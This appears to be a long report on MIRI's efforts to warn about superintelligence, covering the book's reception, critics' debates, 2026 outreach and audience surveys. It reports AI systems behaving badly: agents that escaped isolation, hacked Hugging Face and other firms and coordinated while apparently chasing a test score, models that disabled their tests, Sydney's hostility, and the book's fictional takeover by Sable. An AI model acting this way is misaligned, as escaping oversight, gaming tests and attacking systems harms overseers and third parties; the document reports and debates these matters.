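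In the online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares's *Resources for Chapter 6* lists "How can AI threaten us when it’s stuck inside a computer?" among the topics it skips because the book covers them. The page instead discusses whether people could counter, contain or keep up with a superintelligence. This suits readers who have just scanned the code at the end of the chapter, but someone who arrives from a search engine with the basic question is referred to a book they may not have bought.

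### The launch

MIRI announced the book in May. It published discussion questions for reading groups in *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025) and offered to help run the groups, possibly by providing copies of the book. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote an article for the Atlantic and gave interviews, and an advertising campaign used the slogan "we wish we were exaggerating".

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and strongly recommended the book, reported in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the book reached number eight on Apple's nonfiction list and number two in Britain. Alexander later noted that the book was a New York Times bestseller. These rankings reflect strong sales in its first weeks, but they don't measure how many people finished it.

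Duleba had been most hopeful about officials used to thinking carefully about risk, and the book's website has praise from several of them. Mowshowitz collected the quotations in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, called the book clear and compelling. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, remained sceptical that the present course would lead to extinction, but he allowed that this might be a failure of his imagination and thought the proposals deserved serious consideration. The website's endorsements are a selected sample, but Shanahan's is useful because he took the policy seriously while doubting the title's claim.

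Newspapers and magazines were divided. MIRI (2025) announced in October that the New Yorker had put the book on its list of the year's best so far. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* (2025) carried a summary calling it a blend of "third-rate sci-fi, low-grade tech analysis and bad geopolitical assessment". According to Mowshowitz, the New York Times reviewer was equally harsh, complaining that the book never defined "intelligence" or "superintelligence". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that the book defines superintelligence on page 4 and intelligence on page 20. The New Scientist's reviewer called the arguments superficially appealing but fatally flawed. Mowshowitz said the reviewer hardly explained why, apart from disputing what it means for an AI to "want" something.

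### A title that promises certainty

The more careful critics accepted that the danger was real but objected to the claim that everyone would die, or to the certainty with which it was made. Jakub Kraus argued in Lawfare in December 2025 that the thesis remained unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. He doubted that Yudkowsky and Soares could settle them.

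Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025) made the most detailed case against the book. Collier worries about superintelligence herself and edits Asterisk, a magazine with many readers in MIRI's own circles. She was struck by the chapter on why an AI with alien goals would kill people. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a future full of flourishing people is not the most efficient way to serve alien purposes, and that they could end the chapter there. Collier thought they found this obvious and resented having to defend it. They then answer five hopes, including that people might be useful to the AI, trade with it or make good pets. She found some of the answers good, but said that people had already made all of them in 2008.

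In a later comment, she said she would have agreed with a book claiming an unacceptably high *chance* that we all die. To justify the actual title, Yudkowsky and Soares had to show that nothing anyone now plans to do could work, which is much harder. I think this is the strongest criticism of the book, and they invited it by choosing an unqualified title. The essay at least includes the phrase "upward of 90%".

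The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of today's AI, accepted that rogue AI is possible and that nobody has solved alignment. But he thought the story was very improbable because it depended on a series of improbable events. Mowshowitz replied that Sable keeps backup plans and doesn't need every move to succeed. Marcus's reasoning holds only for a planner with no alternatives. A plan with five steps, each with an even chance of working, succeeds about 3 percent of the time. If the planner has three independent ways to do each step, each with an even chance, then each step works 87.5 percent of the time and the plan about 51 percent. These figures are illustrative and don't estimate how often real AIs would succeed.

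Yudkowsky and Soares list disasters that people ignored, such as leaded petrol. In a Guardian review, *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Shariatmadari (2025) countered with predicted disasters that never came, such as Malthus's famines, and recalled that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". He added that an overconfident, serial prophet of doom can still be right, and that everyone has a motive to disbelieve this prophecy.

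Alexander tried to explain why so many people dismiss the argument for bad reasons. People constantly hear that some trend will ruin everything, whether falling sperm counts, dying insects or collapsing birth rates. They can't investigate each one, so they wait. This habit has prevented some terrible overreactions. Fear of overpopulation did lead to the forced sterilisation of millions of people, but Alexander thought a serious global response would have been far worse. But the habit also left the United States unprepared for COVID. He suggested that a persuasive book would spend less time on why AI is dangerous and more on why people should make an exception for this warning. That is good advice for MIRI, because a clear explanation isn't enough to overcome the habit.

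### Old conclusions and new machines

Collier's main complaint was that Yudkowsky and Soares don't change their minds. In 2008 Yudkowsky pictured AIs as programs that people write by hand, and he doubted that neural networks would amount to much. The book is about neural networks but reaches the same conclusions. Yudkowsky and Soares now argue that AIs will have alien values partly because developers grow them, but Yudkowsky had already predicted alien values in 2006, when he thought developers would design AIs piece by piece.

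Collier thought the new methods might even count against MIRI, because today's AIs learn from human writing and their misbehaviour so far has had understandable causes. A chatbot flatters people, for example, because flattery keeps them using it. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the jealous outbursts of Microsoft's Sydney, but Collier put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million and said hostility like Sydney's was extremely rare.

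In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, MIRI researcher Max Harms (2025) answered Collier point by point. He did not remember Yudkowsky ever being optimistic that people could write the right values by hand. Nobody knew which values to write, or how to write a procedure that would find them. In another discussion, a MIRI employee made the link to neural networks clearer, saying that alignment looked very hard even for a machine whose every part people understood, and that growing AIs nobody understands makes it harder. So the same conclusion can follow for both hand-written AI and neural networks, with a stronger reason for neural networks.

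Harms also described a change in Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky used to warn about near misses, such as an AI that cares about love, life and happiness but not about music or freedom. He now thinks training methods are too crude to come that close. An AI may learn something that matches its makers' wishes in training, but its most extreme form outside training would be nothing like what they wanted. Mink and its nonsense text illustrate this newer worry.

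Harms and Collier were partly arguing about different things when they discussed Sydney. Harms denied that anyone had solved alignment for present models, and offered to bet that a survey of alignment researchers would agree. He mentioned a chatbot that had called itself MechaHitler, users who developed delusions, and AIs that quietly disabled the tests their code was supposed to pass. But Collier, too, said she doubted that present fixes would work on much more capable AIs. She objected that the book used Sydney as evidence without telling readers that companies had since made such behaviour rare. Harms didn't respond to that point, which a general reader would want to know.

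Some readers had hoped for a more technical book. In *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blogger was disappointed not to find a detailed account of how modern AI systems work and why current safety efforts will probably fail. Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote a short, non-technical book, and most of the technical material is in the supplement.

### One night in the story

Greenblatt and Shlegeris complained that MIRI's essay left out the years in which AIs might be about as capable as people. Collier thought the book had the same fault. In her view, Yudkowsky and Soares could justify their certainty only if AI improved greatly and suddenly, yet they gave that idea two sentences in the introduction and never defended it. If AI improves gradually, she argued, people will have more than one chance to get alignment right.

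Yudkowsky told her that his argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. Harms agreed, and checked which claims in a summary of the book by another reviewer, Peter Wildeford, needed one. An AI could have alien goals, and want power to achieve them, however slowly it developed. Harms added that the authors had deliberately written a story in which Sable improves itself very little until it has defeated humanity.

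Collier conceded that "intelligence explosion" had been the wrong term for what she meant, but she still found a leap in the story, in which Sable wakes up overnight wanting to escape for the first time and able to do it. Another commenter said she had misread several details, since earlier versions of Sable had probably had such thoughts without being clever enough to act on them, and human engineers had already built the private language it reasons in. The commenter added that the story depends on three technical advances, about as many as separated GPT-4 from GPT-5.

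The commenter seems right about the details, but Collier asked a good question in return. If Sable only does more intensely what today's models already do, why wouldn't lessons from today's models help to contain it? Harms answered that the lessons are useful but not sufficient. He compared the problem to an asteroid that astronomers noticed late. Engineers know a lot about spacecraft, and all of it is relevant, but they still have only one chance to deflect the asteroid.

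Collier didn't accept that every misaligned superintelligence would be like the asteroid. Harms had defined the "it" of the title as a misaligned superintelligence *capable of taking over the world*, which made failure fatal by definition. But she thought there might be a wide range of capability in which AIs are better than human experts but still can't seize control, because that takes more than intelligence. The biologists she had asked doubted that anyone could design the weapons in such stories without many slow experiments. What happens in that range would depend on how people and other AIs respond. Much of the disagreement over "one shot" depends on how wide the range is, which nobody in the exchange had measured.

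Alexander had noticed the same weak point. Sable becomes dangerous because of "parallel scaling", a fictional technique that lets an AI think much better by using more processors at once. He didn't find the technique absurd, but he suspected it was chosen because it turns a story of many slowly improving AIs into MIRI's story of one AI that suddenly becomes dangerous. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares should have argued for it at length if they considered it likely, and he couldn't see why they had included it if they didn't. Mowshowitz answered that an example can contain a jump without the argument depending on one. That is true, though readers will probably remember Sable longer than the assurances that events could go differently.

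### A distraction from what?

People often object to talk of extinction by saying that AI already harms artists, workers and the poor. Alexander replied briefly that both dangers can be real, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other. Among people who work on AI safety, the complaint was different. The philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, wrote in a short review that the proposed ban was extremely unlikely, might let slower developers catch up with the leaders, and "distracts from" practical work that people could do now.

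In *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger took this to mean that MacAskill was fairly content with the way things were going, and attacked that view. MacAskill denied being content in the comments. He put the risk of an AI takeover between 1 and 10 percent, supported government monitoring of computing power, and thought it would be extremely valuable to be able to slow AI down later. He wanted people to try everything that helps a little, and feared that readers of the book would give up on everything short of a ban.

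MacAskill had in mind a conversation from the year before, when he tried to persuade someone who was rich enough to double all charitable spending on AI safety. The person took the danger seriously but thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI, which they considered a dumb idea, and the conversation failed. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's TIME article was largely to blame. This is one anecdote with a guess about the cause, but it is an example of the harm to moderates that tlevin had warned about in 2024.

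One commenter replied that a plan that would work should be among the things worth trying. Another thought MacAskill's easier wins weren't wins if they left the risk above 50 percent. MacAskill asked how anyone could be confident that all the work people might do, including with help from AIs about as capable as they are, would make no real difference, and said he still hadn't seen the argument for that.

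Shlegeris then told Bensinger privately that he had misread the review, and Bensinger published the conversation. Bensinger admitted he had been overconfident, though he thought MacAskill had played down his own worries. He was surprised by how much they agreed on, including that the companies were reckless and that governments should monitor computing power and might need to halt development. He said MIRI cared far more about those points than about whether the risk was 20 to 50 percent or much higher. Shlegeris replied that Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to build the book around the stronger claim, so critics were entitled to respond to it. Shlegeris was right, and the exchange suggests that the title had a real drawback, since two people who wanted many of the same policies took weeks to establish that they did.

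The policy chapters also drew objections. Yudkowsky and Soares would make it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. The treaty MIRI published two months later set the limit twice as high. Collier wrote that mainstream safety groups thought such rules impossible to carry out and ruinous for the world economy. Harms pointed out that eight chips cost over $200,000 and need a data centre's power and cooling, so few people would notice the limit. He also argued that forgoing future growth is not the same as becoming poorer. He accepted that the share prices of Nvidia and other technology companies might fall, though this could hurt more people than he acknowledged.

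Alexander thought the proposals followed from the authors' assumptions and resembled ordinary arms control. But he wished they had written less about bombing the data centres of countries that refuse, since hostile critics would quote little else, as they had with the TIME article. He was more interested in how anyone would get the major powers to agree. The authors ask leaders to say publicly that they are open to a treaty, and everyone else to talk, report, protest and vote.

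### What admirers liked

Several people who disagreed with the title recommended the book anyway. According to Mowshowitz, Shlegeris called its first two parts the best available explanation of the basic danger for a general audience, but would tell people to skip the third. The physicist Michael Nielsen gave the book five stars despite what he saw as significant holes in its central argument. His main worry was that a superintelligence that obeyed its owners perfectly could still be disastrous, and Yudkowsky and Soares say little about that. The journalist Matthew Yglesias doubted that superintelligence was close and didn't believe the odds of survival were zero, but agreed that building it with present knowledge would be profoundly dangerous.

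Others praised the book for being short. In *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, a reader who knew the field slightly noted that Yudkowsky's thinking was scattered over more than a million words of blog posts. The reviewer had wanted one simple, clear argument and mostly got it. Collier told newcomers to read the old posts instead.

Opinions of the style varied almost as widely. Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *Book Review*, wanted the book to be a wake-up call but found it a chore to read. Mowshowitz reported that Timothy Lee, who rejects the central argument, thought the book surprisingly well written and liked the early chapters best, while the journalist Kelsey Piper found the first half weak and the second stronger. Piper opened her own review, The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, by saying that the only question that matters about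 such a book is whether its claim is true.

Alexander, who puts the chance of catastrophe below 25 percent, made the most generous case for the book. When he was giving out AI safety grants, he asked MIRI why he should fund it instead of organisations with better-connected staff, and MIRI answered "moral clarity". Fifteen years before the book, he thought Yudkowsky was wasting his time writing a Harry Potter novel to teach people how to reason. Hundreds of thousands of people read it, and Alexander still meets students who admit in private that it led them to AI safety. A book asking the public to demand a worldwide ban seemed to him just as unlikely to work, but he noted that most Americans with an opinion about AI already dislike it.

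## MIRI's explainers in 2026: daily commentary, a film FAQ and a year of incidents

In December 2025 MIRI (2025) told its subscribers that the book had people talking about superintelligence and that its staff were spending more and more time with policymakers in Washington. Bourgon had just testified to the Canadian House of Commons. MIRI was also running its first fundraiser in six years, with a goal of $6 million, up to $1.6 million of which would come from a matching grant.

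By 2026 the communications team had finished the website, the book and the online reference that Duleba was planning in 2024. She had chosen to start with durable "rock" material and turned down most press requests in the meantime. The team's biggest new project that year was the "wave" content she had put off, which it published daily.

### AI StopWatch

AI StopWatch is a news channel on the newsletter platform Substack. Part of MIRI's communications team launched it in May 2026 as an experiment, after a month of private testing. The writers usually post two to five short pieces a day, seven days a week. At that rate they would publish about 700 to 1,800 posts a year, whereas the team spent most of 2024 trying to finish a handful of pages. Each evening the writers collect the day's posts into an email, and a few hours later they release it as a podcast of ten to twenty minutes. The podcast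 is for people who subscribe to plenty of podcasts but can't bring themselves to read the news regularly.

In *Against the AI Framing Multiverse*, Howe explained the reasoning with a classroom example. The pupils most likely to speak up in a discussion are the ones who did the reading. But suppose every page they read came from a different book with the same title, so that the hero's family is black on one page and the next page is from a hunting manual. Howe thought AI news was like this. On the same day, sometimes in the same newspaper, one article assumes that AI will take all the jobs and another that it is a useless scam. Some writers think AI can't be dangerous because it only does what people ask, and others think it is dangerous for that reason. MIRI's view, that AI will be dangerous because it *won't* do what people ask, is rarer.

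To measure this, Howe and colleagues collected about 3,400 articles, videos and other items in six months. The AI model Claude Opus picked out up to four unstated assumptions in each, and Claude grouped them once a week. Howe found that events spread some assumptions more than others. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home in April, the number of items expressing the suspect's fear of extinction rose slightly, but far more items soon described such fears as scaremongering or a trick to raise the value of AI companies. Howe called the method crude and told readers not to rely on the charts. MIRI's staff also chose which items to collect, so the charts are a better guide to what the team was reading than to the news as a whole.

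Besides extinction, StopWatch covers jobs, robots, privacy and "slop", the low-quality material people make with AI. MIRI expected this might surprise long-time readers. It hoped that people who don't yet worry about extinction would be more willing to consider its view of the long-term danger if they had first read its writers' honest opinions on other subjects. A critic of the 2024 strategy had recommended something similar, and was told that mixing everyday worries with extinction would only confuse the message.

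The team states its opinion in the tagline, "Dispatches from a world racing to extinction." Otherwise the approach could easily have broken Howe's rule against hiding one's intentions, since a reader might come for news about jobs and learn only later that the writers want to close the industry. The tagline is honest, but it will put off some of the channel's intended audience, which includes Howe's mother and Howe's representative in Congress.

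The wider subject matter also fits awkwardly with Duleba's theory of how a halt would happen. She thought politicians would pass a strong enough law only if they understood that everyone might die. Howe is happy to give "ammunition" to people with their own reasons for wanting to stop the AI race, although the writers try to point out bad arguments on their own side. Such people could be valuable allies, but someone who wants a halt because of unemployment may settle for a tax on AI companies and better benefits, which a reader afraid of extinction has no reason to accept.

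One reader guessed that the project used a lot of staff time and asked how much. Howe had given no figure. The time matters because the same few people maintain the website, where the Briefing still had its old forecast in August.

### The FAQ for filmgoers

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a 104-minute documentary that opened in American cinemas on 26 March 2026, features optimists and people who expect catastrophe. MIRI had no part in making it, though the filmmakers interviewed two MIRI staff. Bensinger and Beckeck write in *"The AI Doc" is coming out March 26* that the MIRI staff Bensinger had asked generally thought the film was as valuable as the book for alerting policymakers and the public. The filmmakers told MIRI that they had sold about 80,000 tickets in ten days.

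The day after the film opened, MIRI published a set of questions and answers for viewers, also called *The AI Doc* (2026). Duleba had wanted this sort of link between a passing event and lasting material. Viewers who look up a question after the film can find an answer there, with links to longer ones.

The FAQ's answers suit newcomers better than the Briefing does. The Briefing has a sentence about what OpenAI "admits" and names no scientists. The FAQ quotes OpenAI's statement about superintelligence at length, then adds that the company disbanded the team it had set up to work on the problem. It also describes an open letter, signed by more than 100,000 people, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The signatories include the two most-cited living AI researchers and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, so officials can see that respected people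 share MIRI's worry.

MIRI also found a simpler illustration of why good behaviour doesn't prove good goals. If you train an AI to paint your house red and it does, it may care about red houses, or it may want your approval, enjoy moving a brush or like bright colours. You can't tell which until you put it somewhere new. This is the same problem as the maze with green doors, explained without technical terms.

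The film's interviewer asks Altman what the company heads will do to keep people safe. Altman answers that they will test each new model carefully, release it gradually, and take the next step if it turns out to be safe. MIRI replies that even excellent testing wouldn't be enough, because engineers can't test what a system would do once it is far more capable than the one they have. This is Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try, and Shlegeris's objections to it apply too.

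Some of the FAQ is less careful. MIRI writes that NASA accepts at most a 1-in-270 chance of killing the crew on a launch, and compares this with an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. He put the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation between 10 and 25 percent, about 27 to 68 times NASA's limit. Amodei was talking about catastrophes in general, not only about everyone dying, though it's still fair to ask why anyone would accept such odds. MIRI also claims that the heads of AI companies "overwhelmingly agree" that their work puts the whole world in great danger, but it gives only Amodei's estimate.

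It similarly quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a well-known sceptic, who wrote that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade". MIRI comments that it is a very big deal if even the sceptics expect human-level AI within several years, but leaves out LeCun's "if not a decade".

Critics of "The Problem" complained in 2025 that MIRI exaggerated how suddenly AI would surpass people. The FAQ has a similar passage, which says only that once an AI can improve itself without human help, people might be using ChatGPT as normal one day and face a superintelligence the next. It doesn't mention that AI could instead stay about as capable as people for several years, though the staff member who had defended the essay wasn't committed to a fast takeoff.

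The FAQ's answers also differ in confidence. Asked whether an AI might come to care about us anyway, MIRI answers "Probably not", but further down it rules out survival altogether if anyone builds a superintelligence with today's knowledge. The second answer is too strong if the first is right.

MIRI recommends the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model for an international response, but doesn't mention how slowly the nuclear powers disarmed, a point that one of Duleba's readers had raised in 2024.

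### Memos, graphics and signed articles

Joe Rogero wrote a series of short memos and summaries. One collects the Chinese government's statements on cooperation over AI. Another describes what MIRI calls the Erdős breakthrough, in which an internal OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry without human help. Others explain the Technical Governance Team's draft treaty and how countries could check compliance with it.

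Several of these come in two forms, a web article and an "official memo". The format addresses a reader's warning to Duleba that busy officials read only what bears directly on their work. Rogero, for example, introduces the mathematical result by explaining that the field has applications in cryptography, wireless communication and medical imaging. MIRI's newsletter was less precise, describing the problem as having been "unsolvable by humans" when it had only been unsolved.

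MIRI also made graphics for readers to share and published an op-ed in The Hill, which many congressional staff read, arguing that the American government should lead the way to a worldwide halt. The op-ed helps the campaign by reaching people who would never visit MIRI's website. Soares and Bourgon appeared on television and in debates far more often than MIRI's staff could manage in 2024. Neil deGrasse Tyson hosted a debate with Soares on the panel and ended it by declaring his support for a treaty banning superintelligence. Two years earlier, one of Duleba's readers had proposed someone like Tyson as MIRI's spokesperson.

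More of the writing now appears under one person's name. Many people had a say in "The Problem", and a staff member gave this as a reason corrections were slow. Howe's essay on StopWatch and Rogero's memos each have a single author, who can be informal and change things quickly. When Aaron Scher of the governance team wrote a statement meant to represent the whole institute, MIRI added that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed it.

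The institute also moved a little closer to the grassroots work it had left to others. Its summer newsletter gave the time, address and registration link for a march in San Francisco against the AI race, and asked readers to contact their political representatives. Anthropic had just written that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, and MIRI thought this made it an excellent moment to ask for a halt.

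### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for much of the industry. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability, and they should have had no access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they also compromised parts of the company's own research systems. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible, and OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for the test.

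The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* adds that the agents were loose for several days before OpenAI noticed, and that nobody had told them to do it. They also broke into other companies. The damage appears to have been limited.

This incident is much better evidence for MIRI's case than anything Bensinger's team could cite when they wrote the essay. It happened by accident on real systems, the developers' precautions failed, and the agents cooperated. METR, the nonprofit that measures AI time horizons, investigated with Redwood Research and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

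That counts against Roko's hope that AIs would find it hard to coordinate, since these agents coordinated without permission. He had in mind rival firms with different owners and reputations to protect, which these agents were not, but the difference would be small if those firms ran copies of the same few models.

The attack is less clear evidence for MIRI's view of what AIs want. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. This could be the kind of proxy goal MIRI predicted, since OpenAI wanted to find out how well the agents could hack and the agents pursued the score. It could also be seen as reward hacking, which researchers had known about for years and which Shlegeris thought they could reduce. Nobody has reported that the agents wanted anything beyond the test, such as power over people. But a system that commits crimes to get a better score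 is already dangerous, and a more capable one might do far more harm for the same reason.

The aftermath also gives the more hopeful side an argument. People regained control, outside investigators could read what the agents had written to one another, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. The incident was roughly the kind of early failure that Shlegeris thought researchers could learn from. Part of the film FAQ is now out of date as well. In March MIRI wrote that AI companies can't thoroughly investigate when their systems misbehave, and generally don't try. By September both OpenAI and Anthropic had published detailed investigations, although neither could say exactly what in the training had caused the behaviour.

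Soares draws the opposite lesson. In an interview for Exame's *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026), he said that today's AIs are safe only because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity. He compared the companies' safety teams to alchemists who fit extractor fans in the laboratory, which help but don't make the potion of immortality work.

The disagreement is about whether the lessons of July will still hold for a system that can win, which the attack can't settle. But the attack does count against one of MIRI's smaller predictions. Bensinger's team had expected observers to see a clumsy early attempt and conclude too soon that such behaviour was harmless. Many people who work on AI safety concluded nearly the opposite. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one.

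### The autumn of 2026

In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. Mowshowitz's *AI #185* (2026) describes a "preference cascade" already under way, in which people who had kept quiet about this fear admitted to it as they saw others do so. He thought Coxon had greatly accelerated it. Mowshowitz shares much of MIRI's outlook and writes for people who follow AI closely, so his account is better evidence of opinion in that circle than of national opinion. But it fits Duleba's 2024 claim that many people agreed with MIRI only in private.

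As of late November, the newest article on MIRI's blog was "Meeting the moment", which began, "The global conversation on AI has begun." MIRI pointed to Coxon's resignation, the incidents, and calls by company heads and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown. Scher similarly stated that policymakers had learned of the danger only recently, although MIRI had warned of it for over two decades.

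These pieces respond to other people's news. MIRI had written its rock content in advance so that explanations would be ready, but accidents and a resignation brought many of the readers. MIRI also offered 1,000 free electronic copies of the book "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". In October it updated its memo on China, a kind of maintenance the Briefing has lacked.

### "Over 50 percent" and "upward of 90 percent"

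In an interview published on 21 October 2026, Soares told Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, that he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years above 50 percent. Newspaper coverage focused more on his retirement savings. The headline of IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026) suggests a recent decision, but Soares said he hadn't paid into his retirement account for a decade. That means he stopped in about 2016, when MIRI still gave even odds of human-level AI by 2048 on its website.

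Soares's lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that MIRI has become less pessimistic since the essay, in which its research leadership put the risk "upward of 90%". The essay's estimate has no deadline and assumes that governments don't respond forcefully. Soares was giving his own forecast of what will happen within ten years, so his figure has to allow for the chance that governments do act.

Someone can easily believe both. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that governments don't respond, a 90 percent chance of extinction if they don't, and an 80 percent chance that extinction would then come within ten years. Together these give 50.4 percent, before adding any risk from a response that fails. These numbers are invented, and "above 50 percent" could mean 51 or 95, so nobody can derive the essay's answer from Soares's.

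Mint compared his estimate with those of Hinton (around 10 percent for the next decade) and Anthropic's Evan Hubinger (more than 10 percent). The gap is large, though Hinton's figures have varied widely.

Soares doesn't rest his case on the exact number. He told Exame to read the book's title like the warning "if our bus goes over that cliff, we'll die". A tree on the cliff face might catch the bus, he said, but common sense is to stop before arguing about the odds. This is a more modest claim than the title makes, and close to the one Collier said she would have accepted.

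But the bus comparison makes stopping look harmless, because the passengers lose only a few minutes. Barnett thinks a halt would deprive many people of medicine that might have saved them, and the reviewer who rejected a long halt thinks it could make later development more dangerous. Anyone who believes either of them has to ask how likely a catastrophe is without a halt, and how long the halt would have to last.

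## What is known about the effect on readers and policymakers

Duleba hoped that people who understood the danger would press for a halt or vote for one. Plenty of evidence shows that people have come across MIRI's argument, and some suggests that hearing it can change what they believe, but nobody has shown that the argument has made a halt more likely.

### Sales, praise and interviews

Reach is the easiest effect to measure. According to MIRI's mid-2026 newsletter, *Announcing*, the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was available in seven languages besides English, and a clip of Soares speaking at Harvard had gone viral on TikTok. The animation studio Rational Animations had also made a video based on the book's chapter about why alignment is hard. But people who buy a book with that title may already agree with it, and people share clips they find ridiculous as well as clips they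 find convincing.

Praise from well-known people is slightly better evidence, because they had at least considered the argument. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares noted that many of the book's endorsements came from strangers, some of them sceptical at first. He took this as an early sign that people with very different outlooks will accept the argument if they hear it made with conviction. He may be right, but the endorsements would be stronger evidence if MIRI said how many people it had asked.

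In *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), a report in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, Soares complained that many people misunderstand the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and think humanity is doomed. "The book title starts with 'If,'" he said. People who misread it this way have no reason to write to a senator, because they think everyone will die whatever happens.

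MIRI studied its readers in 2024 through message tests and long conversations, but this work is hard to judge because MIRI's review of the year gave no sample sizes, questions or results. Some staff later held similar conversations with people they knew, and the team wanted to test its messages jointly with other organisations. Long conversations are a good way to find out where listeners get stuck, but they can't show how many people a finished page would persuade. According to MIRI's *Mitchell Howe* page, Howe is now responsible for monitoring how effective MIRI's messages are.

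### The Harvard survey

The only published measurements of the effect of MIRI's own argument come from the talk in the TikTok clip, which Soares gave at the Harvard Science Center on 11 March 2026. He summarised the book's case for about 13 minutes, then took questions for about 35 minutes from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and for another 13 from the audience. Kestin raised objections he had gathered beforehand, including the idea that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) reported what the audience thought before and after, so the speaker and the moderator were also the researchers.

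About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares could match the two sets of answers for 89 of them. The question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent.

The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, which makes the change look larger than it was, since 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Estimates changed most among the people who knew least.

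| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

Another person, who had heard nothing before, also gave a higher estimate afterwards. Kestin and Soares suggested that the experts may have been better able to weigh the objections, such as the one about human writing. Only two experts changed their answers, so this is a guess, as Kestin and Soares acknowledged.

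They also calculated a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favour of a real shift. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 went up. If each had been as likely to go down as up, the chance of this particular pattern would be (1/2)³⁵. If each had a 29-in-35 chance of going up, it would be (29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶, which is about 3,700 times larger. But 29 in 35 is the value that fits the data best, so any other value would give a smaller ratio. The ratio shows only that the upward movement was probably not luck. It can't distinguish people who found Soares convincing from people who felt they ought to agree after an hour with him.

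Anonymous answers reduce that pressure, as Kestin and Soares said, but don't remove it. There was also no comparison group that heard a talk on a different subject. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to skip the second, the result overstates the talk's effect. Nobody reported surveying the audience again a month later, when the teacher in Duleba's example would have begun to forget.

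The audience was also unusual. Even before the talk, its median estimate was ten times the 5 percent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, although the 2023 question didn't include the assumption that companies would proceed unimpeded. Nearly half of the audience said they already knew a great deal about the subject or were experts.

In the survey's other main question, Kestin and Soares asked whether people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. Strong agreement rose from 73 to 85 percent. Agreement is weak evidence of support for a halt, the policy MIRI wants, because heads of AI companies signed the statement and kept building AI. MIRI told its subscribers that the talk "made waves, according to a survey", but the survey covered only people in the room.

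### Experiments on extinction warnings

To isolate the effect of messages about AI, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, five about its present harms, five about its benefits, or nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times so that the items differed only in content.

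The extinction items made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one point while the rest stayed put. On a ten-point scale the effect was less certain, and it was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

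The experiments mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, and found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, the extinction items seemed to make present harms look less serious, by 0.42 points out of ten, but the third did not repeat this result. People in every group remained more worried about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, points out that these findings are about individuals. Talk of extinction could still draw money, experts and regulators away from other problems.

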